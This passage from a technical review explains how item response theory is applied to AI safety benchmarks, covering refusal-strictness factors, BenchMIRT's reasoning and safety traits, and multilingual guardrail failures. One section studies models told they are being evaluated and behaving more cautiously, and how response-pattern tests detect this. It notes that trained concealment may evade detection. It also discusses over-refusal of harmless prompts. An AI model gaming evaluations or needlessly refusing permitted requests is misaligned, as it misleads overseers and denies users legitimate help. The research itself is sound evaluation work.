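None of these studies compares shared capability errors with shared safety errors on the same items, so the Kronecker restriction remains untested. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected item-level responses from up to 192 language models, but only on safety benchmarks. An analyst could test the restriction with Plaut's grades for 27 language models on the 144 ToolEmu cases, by computing the cross-model correlation for C and for S in each of the 351 pairs of models and checking whether the two agree. Each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.08.

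## Item response models of eight safety benchmarks

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models in which the chance that a test-taker passes an item depends on a latent trait of the test-taker and on properties of the item. The analyst estimates both from the pattern of responses. Psychologists developed IRT for exams and questionnaires. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and three colleagues, two of them at the UK AI Security Institute, applies it to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, with up to 192 language models as test-takers. Each language model answered each item once, at temperature zero. A pass is the response the benchmark rewards, which is usually a refusal if the request is harmful, an answer if the request only looks harmful, and a true statement if the question is factual.

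### Difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives the chance that language model m passes item i as

P(i, m) = logistic[α(i) × (θ(m) − d(i))]

Here θ(m) is the trait, d(i) is the item's difficulty and α(i) is its discrimination. The difficulty is the trait level at which a language model has a one-half chance of passing the item, and the discrimination determines how steeply the chance rises around that level. The response trees for refusals used the same formula with every α(i) equal to 1.

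| Chance of passing | Trait −1 | Trait 0 | Trait +1 | Trait +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1: difficulty 0, discrimination 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Item 2: difficulty 0, discrimination 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Item 3: difficulty 1.5, discrimination 2 | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% |

Items 1 and 2 are equally difficult, but a language model at trait level +1 is 76 percentage points more likely to pass item 2 than one at −1, and only 24 points more likely to pass item 1. Item 3 discriminates as sharply as item 2, but around a higher trait level. It barely separates language models below zero, because nearly all of them fail it.

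Passing an item raises a language model's estimated trait more if the item discriminates sharply. Suppose two models each pass only one of the first two items, so both have a pass rate of 50%. If traits follow a standard normal distribution, the most probable trait is +0.37 for the model that passed item 2, the more discriminating item, and −0.37 for the model that passed item 1.

The Fisher information of an item, α² × P × (1 − P), measures how much a response narrows down the trait. For a language model with a trait value of 0, the information is 1 for item 2 and about 0.06 for item 1, so one response to item 2 gives as much information as about 16 responses to item 1. At a trait value of +2, item 2 provides only 0.07, compared with 0.79 for item 3. The standard error of a trait estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

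Rivera and colleagues compared the 2PL with simpler and richer versions. The one-parameter version (1PL) gives all items the same discrimination. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected it on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each. The three-parameter version (3PL) adds a floor on the chance of passing. By AIC, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, the floor improved the model only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some answers regardless of the language model's trait. By BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily, the 1PL was best on seven of the eight benchmarks. Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, but it also shows how little evidence there is about each item's discrimination.

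### From responses to trait estimates

The analyst knows neither the traits nor the item properties at the start. Rivera and colleagues first estimated the item properties by marginal maximum likelihood, which does not require a separate estimate of each trait. It assumes that traits follow a standard normal distribution, with density φ, across language models. This assumption also fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. If x(i, m) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the likelihood is

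L = ∏ₘ ∫ [ ∏ᵢ P(i, θ)^x(i, m) × (1 − P(i, θ))^(1 − x(i, m)) ] φ(θ) dθ

The square bracket contains the probability of one language model's whole pattern of passes and fails if its trait were θ. The integral averages this probability over all possible values of θ, and the outer product multiplies these averages across language models. An algorithm estimates each language model's probable trait values from the current item properties, then uses those values to improve the item properties, and repeats both steps until L stops rising.

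Next, Rivera and colleagues held the item properties fixed and found the most probable trait value for each language model, given its responses and the normal distribution. Unlike raw pass rates, these estimates stay on one scale even if language models answer different items. But zero on that scale is the average of the language models in the panel, which need not be a safe level.

Multiplying over language models assumes that they respond independently, which is doubtful when some share a developer or a base model. Multiplying over items assumes local independence, meaning that a language model's responses to different items are independent once its trait is known.

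### Eight traits, three factors

Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight trait estimates. They then used factor analysis to find how few factors could reproduce the correlations among these estimates. The factor analysis included the 134 language models that had a valid score on every retained item. The item counts below exclude items that all language models passed or all failed.

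| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering requests that only look harmful | LLM judge | 1,318 | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
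| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text similarity | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful in context | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight traits, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index, which should be above 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. One version of a comparison with random data supported three factors and another supported two. A measure of absolute misfit was too high throughout. Rivera and colleagues use the three-factor solution but consider it firmly established only that there are at least two factors.

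The clearest pattern is that language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench traits correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A language model could therefore score higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third simply by refusing more requests of both kinds. Averaging the three scores partly cancels the differences between language models. With 25 well-chosen items, Rivera and colleagues could reproduce the ranking on this average with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, but the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety because it rewards needless refusals.

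Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65). The factor names are interpretations, and the factors also match the type of scorer exactly. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use an LLM as the judge, while both on the contextual-harm factor use string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the same factor as HarmBench. Rescoring the answers to those two benchmarks with HarmBench's judge would show whether the different scorers caused this separation.

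The truthfulness factor may also reflect general capability. TruthfulQA scores largely tracked general capability in *Safetywashing*, but the eight benchmarks include no capability test that could show whether the same is true here. An analyst could estimate correlations between capability and safety traits by adding capability benchmarks that the same language models had answered, though only across models.

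### Estimating the traits in one stage

Multidimensional IRT (MIRT) can estimate the item properties and the correlations between traits together. Give language model m a trait θ(k, m) for each benchmark k, and let its eight traits follow a multivariate normal distribution with correlation matrix Φ. If item i belongs to benchmark k, then

P(i, m) = logistic[α(i) × (θ(k, m) − d(i))]

Each benchmark taken alone follows the ordinary 2PL, so an analyst can estimate its items separately and then recover Φ from the trait estimates. The results of separate and joint estimation converge as benchmarks get longer. With shorter benchmarks, correlations between the trait estimates are attenuated in the same way as correlations between total scores, so Rivera and colleagues regard their factor correlations as conservative. This reasoning would not hold for capability and safety scores from the same runs,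 because those scores share errors.

They also state that separate fitting loses no information about the items. It loses a little, because a language model's SORRY-Bench responses help to estimate its HarmBench trait. But with at least 200 items per benchmark, the estimate of each trait is already fairly precise without that help.

The designs agree only if no item depends on more than one trait, so they disagree when items need both capability and safety. Suppose a benchmark credits only tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule, and that capability and safety matter equally and are uncorrelated across language models. A 2PL with one trait would estimate a blend of the two that correlates at about 0.71 with each. In the second stage, safe agents would then appear capable only because the items require both traits. Factor analysis cannot separate the two traits, because the first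 stage has reduced the responses to one number per language model.

To check the assumption in their own data, Rivera and colleagues fitted MIRT models in which every item could depend on every trait:

P(i, m) = logistic[α(i)′θ(m) − h(i)]

Here α(i) and θ(m) are vectors with one entry per trait, and h(i) sets the item's difficulty. The last column of the table shows the typical probability that the statistical model gave to an observed response, calculated from the likelihood for held-out language models.

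| Traits | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | BIC (lower is better) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 582,104 | 66.0% |
| 2 | 14,718 | 570,869 | 67.4% |
| 3 | 6,794 | 573,025 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 2,286 | 582,976 | 68.4% |

A second trait clearly improves the predictions, a third improves them less, and BIC is lowest with two traits. The gains per response are small but add up over more than 5,000 items. The opposition between OR-Bench-Hard and the harm-refusal benchmarks appeared even with one trait. These results support the broad structure well, but the fits used up to about 25,000 parameters for only 134 language models, so how individual items depend on several traits remains poorly measured.

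### Few language models, many items

IRT studies of people often have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred items, whereas studies of language models usually have many items and few models. More items make the estimates of each model's traits more precise, but the precision of an item's estimated properties depends mainly on how many models answered it.

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. If every language model above a certain trait level passes an item and every one below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. This can easily happen by chance in a small panel. Rivera and colleagues therefore used a log-normal prior for discrimination and a normal prior for the item's intercept to pull back extreme values.

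They tested the effect by splitting the language models into random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They then picked the 25 most discriminating items in the first half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The items kept 28% of it on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors, and 68% and 76% with them. Some loss is inevitable because choosing the highest estimates also selects ones inflated by chance. The trait estimates are less vulnerable to chance than the individual discrimination estimates because they combine hundreds of items.

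Unstable items matter more when an evaluator uses them to build a shorter test. Rivera and colleagues chose three sets of 25 items, one for each factor, and tested them on language models that they had not used to choose the items. Rankings from the short tests correlated with the full rankings at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random sets of the same size. The gain was large only for truthfulness. Adaptive tests, which select each item based on the answers so far, did better than random items when the tests were very short, but with 50 items, random selection predicted the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

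IRT can also flag a language model whose responses do not fit its estimated trait, for example one that fails easy items but passes hard ones. Rivera and colleagues told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on all HarmBench items or only on some. A test of response patterns caught 90% to 97% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones, because uniform caution looks like a higher trait. The test also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary language models. Comparing the estimated trait with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. A language model trained to hide such behaviour might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

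Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, used simulation to study small panels. They took item properties and capability distributions from six benchmarks, generated artificial responses under three IRT models, and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few language models or when their capabilities were not normally distributed. Safety panels are at risk of both problems because they are small and the habits of a few developers may group the models into clusters instead of a normal distribution.

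A large panel of models does not guarantee a good fit. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted a three-parameter logistic (3PL) model to capability benchmarks and to TruthfulQA, using more than 3,000 language models. Their TruthfulQA fit scored 0.069 on a standard measure of misfit, where values above 0.10 count as poor. MetaBench, an earlier IRT study, had not reported this measure, so Li, Tang and colleagues computed it for that study's TruthfulQA fit and obtained 0.139.

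Traits are also hard to estimate for language models that score near the ceiling. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a 2PL model to each of six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models per benchmark. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They present this spread as extra resolution among the safest models. But on a test of 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and one failure, so a trait estimate at the very top depends on a handful of responses and on how well the curve describes them.

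### An audit of HarmBench

The two-stage design assumes that each benchmark measures one trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this for HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using published scores of 81 language models on 398 items. Two LLM judges had rated each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the highest rating. They excluded three other datasets of harmful requests because language models passed 92% to 94% of the items, which left too little variation to analyse.

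HarmBench has three kinds of item. Standard items are direct harmful requests, contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items are requests for protected text. Stewart and colleagues compared two IRT models, one with a single trait for all items and one with a separate but correlated trait for each kind. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted both models to the rest, and measured prediction error on the hidden responses by log-loss (lower is better).

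| IRT model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One trait, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One trait, 1PL | 0.330 |
| One trait, 3PL | 0.322 |
| Three traits by kind of item, 2PL | 0.258 |
| Seven traits by kind of harm, 2PL | 0.255 |

The result for the one-trait 2PL is suspicious because, by the published AIC values, it fitted even the responses used for estimation worse than the 1PL. The 1PL is a special case of the 2PL, and a model successfully fitted by maximum likelihood cannot fit worse than its special case, so the fast approximate estimation method probably failed. Stewart and colleagues sensibly compared the three-trait version with the 3PL instead, and the three-trait version did better in all five random splits. The typical probability per response was 72% for the 3PL and 77% for the three-trait version.

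The traits for standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing protected text depends largely on what a language model memorised, so copyright items measure both a capability and a willingness to refuse. Rivera and colleagues' 296 HarmBench items appear to exclude the copyright items. Without them, using two traits instead of one still reduced log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278. The one-trait model was again a 2PL, so a check against a 1PL or 3PL would make this smaller difference more convincing.

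Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when language models from different groups have the same trait level but different chances of passing an item. They sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic language models into three bands by estimated trait level and compared the odds of passing each item within the bands. To set a threshold, they repeated the comparison on 5,000 simulated datasets with no group differences. Thirteen items exceeded the threshold when they matched language models on a single trait, but only one did when they matched them separately for each kind of item.

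The 13 flags may therefore have arisen because the single trait combined several kinds of behaviour. Although only one flag remains with separate traits, the developers' language models may still behave differently, because those traits are estimated from the same items and can hide a real difference between developers. The test could also miss a moderate difference because one group has only 11 language models.

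### Testing local independence

Hardy and colleagues define local independence as

P(x(1), …, x(n), given θ) = P(x(1), given θ) × … × P(x(n), given θ)

Two requests that differ by only a few words would violate the assumption that responses are independent given the trait. A language model that refuses one will usually refuse the other, even if its trait makes refusal 50% likely. The analyst then counts the same evidence twice. If every item had an exact duplicate, the standard errors of the trait estimates would be 29% too small.

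The usual test is Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across test-takers. In a physics test, *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found a Q3 of 0.51 for two questions because the second built on the first. That study flagged pairs with a Q3 above 0.20 or below -0.20. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* instead flags pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.20 above the average for all pairs, a rule based on simulations.

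Fixed thresholds work badly with small panels. With 134 language models, chance would put roughly 2% of pairs beyond a threshold of 0.20, or about 900 of the 43,660 pairs among HarmBench's 296 items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies scoring criteria, sets the threshold by simulation instead. It leaves the two criteria under test out of the trait estimate so they cannot influence their own predictions. It then generates datasets in which local independence holds, repeats the estimation on each, and takes the value that only 5% of pairs exceed. An evaluator would check whether many more than 5% of the real pairs exceed that value.

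A high Q3 can come from a trait missing elsewhere in the model rather than from a fault in the two items. As the review *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains, these tests check whether the whole IRT model holds for all items. Analysts who know in advance which items belong together, such as translations of one question, can address this by giving each group its own additional trait. The capability and safety scores of a single run also form such a group.

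### Using probabilities as well as passes

Evaluators can partly make up for a small panel by collecting more information from each language model. On a multiple-choice question, some systems reveal the probability they assign to each option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong scores in one 2PL. If q is the probability of the correct option and P is the chance that the 2PL predicts, the response adds

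q × log P + (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

to the quantity that the estimation maximises. A probability of 0.7 therefore counts as seven tenths of a pass and three tenths of a fail. For a right-or-wrong score, q is 1 or 0 and the expression is the usual log-likelihood.

In simulations that began with 100 language models that had only right-or-wrong scores, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. The size of this advantage depends on the noise level of the probabilities, which Takayama and Shimizu chose for the simulation. Adding right-or-wrong scores to an accurate set of probabilities could make the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives noisy and precise responses the same weight.

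They then applied the method to MMLU, combining probabilities from the Hugging Face leaderboard with right-or-wrong scores from HELM for 6,544 language models. The 22 models in both sources usually had higher trait estimates from their HELM scores. Much of this difference arises because HELM uses a temperature of zero, which turns a probability of 0.6 for the correct option into a certain pass, as in Miller's true-or-false example. Combining the two sources on one scale assumes that the expected probability equals the chance of a correct answer, which is untrue here.

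The data also showed patterns by model family. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated trait against average probability for high-school government and politics, language models derived from Mistral's formed a largely separate curve. The curves nearly merged when Takayama and Shimizu weighted each item by its discrimination, but this does not show that the families answer alike, because the estimation method forces the weighted average to follow the trait closely. The developer comparison on HarmBench tested for the same kind of difference.

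All of this work concerns capability. Free-text refusals have no option probabilities, so the nearest equivalent for safety is the share of safe answers over several runs. Repeated runs would be useful on some of the eight benchmarks. When Rivera and colleagues queried language models again at temperature zero, the typical language model changed its result on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items. Repeated runs measure each language model more precisely, but they don't add independent test-takers. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the errors in the estimated item properties fell with the square root of the number of language models, so halving the errors would take four times as many language models.

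## Items that depend on both reasoning and safety

A statistical model with one trait per benchmark cannot describe an item that tests both reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, contains such items. One asks about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A language model can get it wrong because it makes assumptions about old people or because it loses track of who is who.

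*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, tries to separate these influences with a single multidimensional IRT model. Ai2 fitted the model to the responses of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH. The other ten test safety, including HarmBench, WildJailbreak, BBQ and WMDP. The method recovered two main traits without information about what each benchmark measured. Ai2 calls these traits general reasoning and safety.

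### A weighted sum of two traits

Ai2 describes the method in words and prints no equation. The standard equation for two traits has the same form as the one Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give for capability tests:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α(C, i) × θ(C, m) + α(S, i) × θ(S, m) − h(i)

As before, P is the chance of a pass and h(i) sets the item's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of a pass, which is 0 when the chance is 50%, 1 when it is 73% and 2 when it is 88%. The traits θ(C, m) and θ(S, m) are general reasoning and safety, respectively. The weights α(C, i) and α(S, i) determine how strongly passing the item depends on each trait.

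The table describes three imaginary language models. Elm reasons well but is unsafe, Fir is safe but reasons badly, and Hazel is average in both respects. The last three columns give each model's chance of passing each of three items. The first two items follow the equation above with h(i) = 0.

| | Reasoning | Safety | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1.5 and 0.5 | Both traits required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
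| Elm | +1.5 | −1.5 | 50% | 82% | 15% |
| Fir | −1.5 | +1.5 | 50% | 18% | 15% |
| Hazel | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With equal weights, Elm's log-odds are 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, the same as Fir's and Hazel's. Strength in one trait makes up for weakness in the other, so psychologists call this form compensatory. With weights of 1.5 on reasoning and 0.5 on safety, Elm's log-odds are 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, and Elm does much better than Fir.

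Swapping those two weights would put Fir ahead of Elm, so no single trait can rank the two correctly on every item. In general, a single scale requires the language models to rank in the same order on every item, according to *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab.

### When both traits are necessary

Compensation makes little sense for some items. If an agent must finish a task without breaking a rule, extra skill at the task cannot cancel out a broken rule. A non-compensatory statistical model multiplies two chances instead of adding two traits:

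P = logistic[α(C, i) × (θ(C, m) − d(C, i))] × logistic[α(S, i) × (θ(S, m) − d(S, i))]

The chance of passing an item is the chance of meeting its reasoning demand multiplied by the chance of meeting its safety demand. Each demand has its own difficulty d. The product can never exceed the smaller factor, so a serious weakness in either trait limits the chance of a pass.

The last column of the table uses this form, with both discriminations set to 1.7 and both difficulties set to −0.52. Hazel meets each demand 71% of the time and both together 50% of the time. Elm meets the reasoning demand 97% of the time but the safety demand only 16% of the time, so it meets both 15% of the time.

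The choice of form affects what an analyst would expect from further training. If a developer raised Elm's reasoning from +1.5 to +3, the prediction would rise from 50% to 82% for the compensatory item with equal weights, but only from 15% to 16% for the non-compensatory item.

Data can easily fail to show which form is right. When a language model's two traits are equal, its chances of passing these two items are within three percentage points of each other at every trait level. The difference shows only in language models with unequal traits, like Elm and Fir, and a panel in which capability and safety rise together contains few of them. Ai2 reports no comparison between the two forms.

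### Scale and rotation

Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the zero and unit of a trait scale are conventions, so differences between language models have meaning but ratios do not. For example, a reasoning trait of +2 does not mean twice as much reasoning as +1. Responses alone do not determine the numbers on the scale, because doubling every model's reasoning trait and halving every reasoning weight would leave all the pass chances unchanged.

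A second trait adds another freedom, because an analyst can rotate the two axes. For example, turning them by 45 degrees replaces reasoning and safety with

u = [θ(C) + θ(S)] / √2 and v = [θ(S) − θ(C)] / √2

The weights change by the same formulas. Elm's traits become u = 0 and v = −2.12, and the item with weights 1 and 1 now has a weight of 1.41 on u and 0 on v. Elm's log-odds on this item are still 0, and the log-odds for every other language model and item are also unchanged. An analyst who used these axes might call u overall quality and v caution relative to skill, and the responses would support those labels exactly as well as they support reasoning and safety.

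Analysts often assume that the two traits are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. This fixes each trait's zero point and unit, and the correlation between the traits, but not the rotation, because rotating the axes leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The analyst therefore needs a further rule, such as varimax, which rotates the axes until most items have a large weight on one trait and a small weight on the other.

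Each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch, it found the same two traits. This suggests that the estimation is stable, but it does not show that reasoning and safety are the only valid axes, because any fixed rule for choosing the rotation would give the same axes each time.

An analyst can also fix the rotation by deciding in advance which items depend on which traits. Stewart and colleagues did this by giving each of HarmBench's three kinds of item its own trait. That fit used 1,039 parameters. A three-trait fit in which every item could depend on every trait used 2,631 and predicted hidden responses less well (a log-loss of 0.284 against 0.258). The constraints made the traits interpretable and improved the predictions, probably because 81 language models are too few to estimate the larger fit's weights well.

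BBQ items may depend on both reasoning and safety, which a model that assigns each item to one trait cannot represent. If the two traits are uncorrelated, a weaker constraint is enough to stop the reasoning axis from rotating. An analyst can set the safety weight to zero for a single mathematics item that depends on reasoning. Doing this for several such items would be more robust, since any one of them might be unusual.

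Krumdick and colleagues instead added a general trait that affects all items, and trained the statistical model so that this trait alone would predict responses as well as possible. The remaining traits then describe departures from general ability. On a mixture of reasoning and safety tests, this approach could give axes closer to u and v than to Ai2's axes, even if both methods predicted the responses equally well.

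### The sign of the safety trait

The direction of a trait is also a convention, since reversing the signs of the trait and all its weights leaves the predictions unchanged. This affects how to read Ai2's published table, where the safety trait has a correlation of −0.90 with WildJailbreak scores and similar correlations with most other safety benchmarks. Either higher trait values mean less safe models, or the benchmark scores count successful attacks.

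A high score on the ten safety tests very likely means safer behaviour. The tests come from the suite that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that one language model scored 99.6% on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and 5.7% on its harmless ones. If a high score on harmful prompts meant compliance, this model would help with almost every harmful request and refuse almost every harmless one. It is far more plausible that it refuses nearly everything.

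*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the suite, likewise counts refusals of unsafe requests as passes. Ai2 also writes that strong performance on jailbreak benchmarks was associated with safety. Higher values on the table's safety axis must therefore mean lower safety, so the correlations below have the opposite sign from the printed ones.

### What Ai2 found

The table gives the correlation between each benchmark's scores and each of the two traits across the 100 language models. With 100 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.26 in size to be significant at the 1% level.

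| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +0.97 | +0.21 |
| MATH | +0.70 | +0.41 |
| WildJailbreak | +0.14 | +0.90 |
| HarmBench | +0.32 | +0.90 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | +0.84 |
| XSTest | +0.46 | +0.53 |
| ToxiGen | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| BBQ | +0.85 | +0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ scores follow reasoning closely and have almost no relation to the safety trait. *Safetywashing* had found a similar link between capability and total scores on the BBQ questions that have a definite answer. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect a language model's reading more than its prejudices. BBQ may still be able to measure prejudice, because the *Olmo 3* results list its accuracy separately from its two bias scores, and a pass-or-fail analysis of single items presumably uses accuracy.

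Models with less dangerous knowledge score higher on WMDP, so scores fall as reasoning improves. *Safetywashing* reports the same pattern. WMDP scores are not significantly correlated with the safety trait. Averaging them with the jailbreak test scores would lower the safety scores of strong reasoners without showing much about how they respond to harmful requests.

XSTest is split almost evenly. Some of its prompts are harmful and others only look harmful, so a model must refuse the first kind and answer the second to pass. If the two traits are uncorrelated, the sum of their squared correlations with a benchmark's scores is the share of variance they explain together. That share is about 91% for HarmBench, 49% for XSTest and 26% for ToxiGen, a test of toxic text about demographic groups. Language models averaged 92% on ToxiGen, which leaves little variation to explain.

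A single benchmark can also contain different kinds of items. In WildJailbreak, the 2,000 harmful prompts depend mainly on safety, while the 250 harmless ones lean towards reasoning. HarmBench's standard and contextual items align with safety, but its copyright items lean towards reasoning. Stewart and colleagues, using different language models and judges, also found that the copyright items differed from the others, so this result is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

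Ai2's safety trait probably measures a language model's tendency to refuse more than its judgement about when to refuse. Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlate with the trait at 0.84 or more, and all six mainly reward refusing harmful requests. The model that answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would probably score near the top on this trait.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, language models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. This result and Ai2's link between harmless prompts and reasoning can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because an item with a harmless prompt may have a positive weight on reasoning and a negative weight on safety. The earlier study could not have detected the positive weight because none of its eight benchmarks tested reasoning.

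Ai2 does not report the correlation between its reasoning and safety traits, which is central to joint modelling of language models. Its table still limits the possible values, because a partial correlation cannot exceed 1 in size. MMLU-Pro's correlations with reasoning and safety, 0.97 and 0.21, imply a minimum of about −0.03 for the correlation between the traits. StrongReject's correlations, −0.16 and 0.84, imply a maximum of about 0.40. Reasoning and safety were therefore at most moderately related in this panel. If the fit assumed uncorrelated traits, though, a value near zero would partly reflect that assumption.

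### Predictions and their limits

Ai2 hid some responses and used BenchMIRT to predict them. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler rule that assumes a language model does as well on each item as on the benchmark overall.

This comparison does not show how much the second trait contributes, because the simpler rule ignores item difficulty. Suppose every language model passed the same half of a benchmark and failed the other half. The simpler rule would be right 50% of the time, while a statistical model with item difficulties and no traits could be right every time. A one-trait IRT model would have been a more informative comparison.

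Krumdick and colleagues compared a multidimensional model with a one-trait model and simple averages, using a dataset of 65 language models and 109,564 items. Given a new language model's responses to only 16 items, the multidimensional model predicted that language model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points, better than either alternative. The tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and finance, so the result supports using several traits in general but provides little evidence about safety.

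Plain averages did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models on randomly hidden items. This is expected, because a language model's average on some items of a benchmark directly estimates its average on the others, while BenchMIRT's two traits leave out anything specific to that benchmark. The average is enough for someone who wants only a ranking on an existing benchmark. The traits are more useful for finding out why two language models with the same average fail on different items.

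Ai2 also used the item estimates to shorten the benchmarks. The most informative 10% of items generally gave nearly the same results for the language models' traits as the full set, and half the items often came closer still. Ai2 tested this on the same benchmarks it used to fit BenchMIRT, so a shortened test might be less accurate for new language models. Ai2 also warns that someone could use the item estimates to remove the most informative safety items, leaving a test that an unsafe language model could pass.

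All 100 language models came out by March 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones. The traits also depend on the benchmarks. A truthfulness trait like the one in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* was unlikely to appear, because none of the 16 benchmarks tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Each item has at most 100 responses, so the small-panel problems that Jiang and colleagues studied apply here too, and conclusions about groups of items are more reliable than conclusions about single items.

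### Dividing a safety failure across languages

BenchMIRT divides the ability to pass into two traits. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, kept a single safety trait and divided the difficulty of an item instead. They wanted to know why a language model that refuses a harmful request in English might comply with the same request in another language. Their equation for the chance of a safe response by language model m to prompt i in language L is

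P = logistic{α(i) × [θ(m) + δ(m, L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i, L)]}

| Term | Meaning | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| θ(m) | The language model's general safety | It is safer than others across the prompts |
| δ(m, L) | Its change in safety in language L | It alone becomes more or less safe in L, whatever the prompt |
| β(i) | The prompt's hardness in English | Most language models fail on it in English |
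| γ(L) | The general difficulty of language L | Most language models fail more in L on most prompts |
| τ(i, L) | The prompt's particular gap in L | Most language models fail on this prompt in L, but not on others |

Suppose a language model gives a safe response to a prompt 88% of the time in English and 73% of the time in Bengali. If α(i) is 1, the sum in the square brackets falls from 2 in English to 1 in Bengali. A δ of −1, a γ of 1 or a τ of 1 would explain the fall by itself. The analyst can tell them apart only by looking at other prompts and other language models.

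Even the full data leave some of these terms undetermined. Adding 1 to γ for Bengali and subtracting 1 from τ for every Bengali prompt changes no prediction. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave similarly in all languages and used a prior that held their τ close to zero. The prior for the other prompts pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few remain large. They also set γ, δ and τ to zero in English. A similar exchange is possible between γ and the average of δ, since a weakness that all language models share in Bengali is the same as Bengali being difficult.

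The choice of English as the reference affects some results. Zhang and colleagues refitted the statistical model with each of the other nine languages as the reference and listed the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the largest gaps each time. The average overlap they report implies that two such lists typically share about 55 pairs. Only three or four would be expected by chance, so the gaps are not arbitrary. However, whether a particular pair makes the list may depend on the reference language.

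### What the division showed

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. They collected ten responses to each prompt in each language from each of 61 configurations, for a total of 1.9 million responses. Most of the configurations were the same language models at different sampling settings. GPT-5.2 judged the safety of the responses and agreed well with human raters on 300 of them (a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83).

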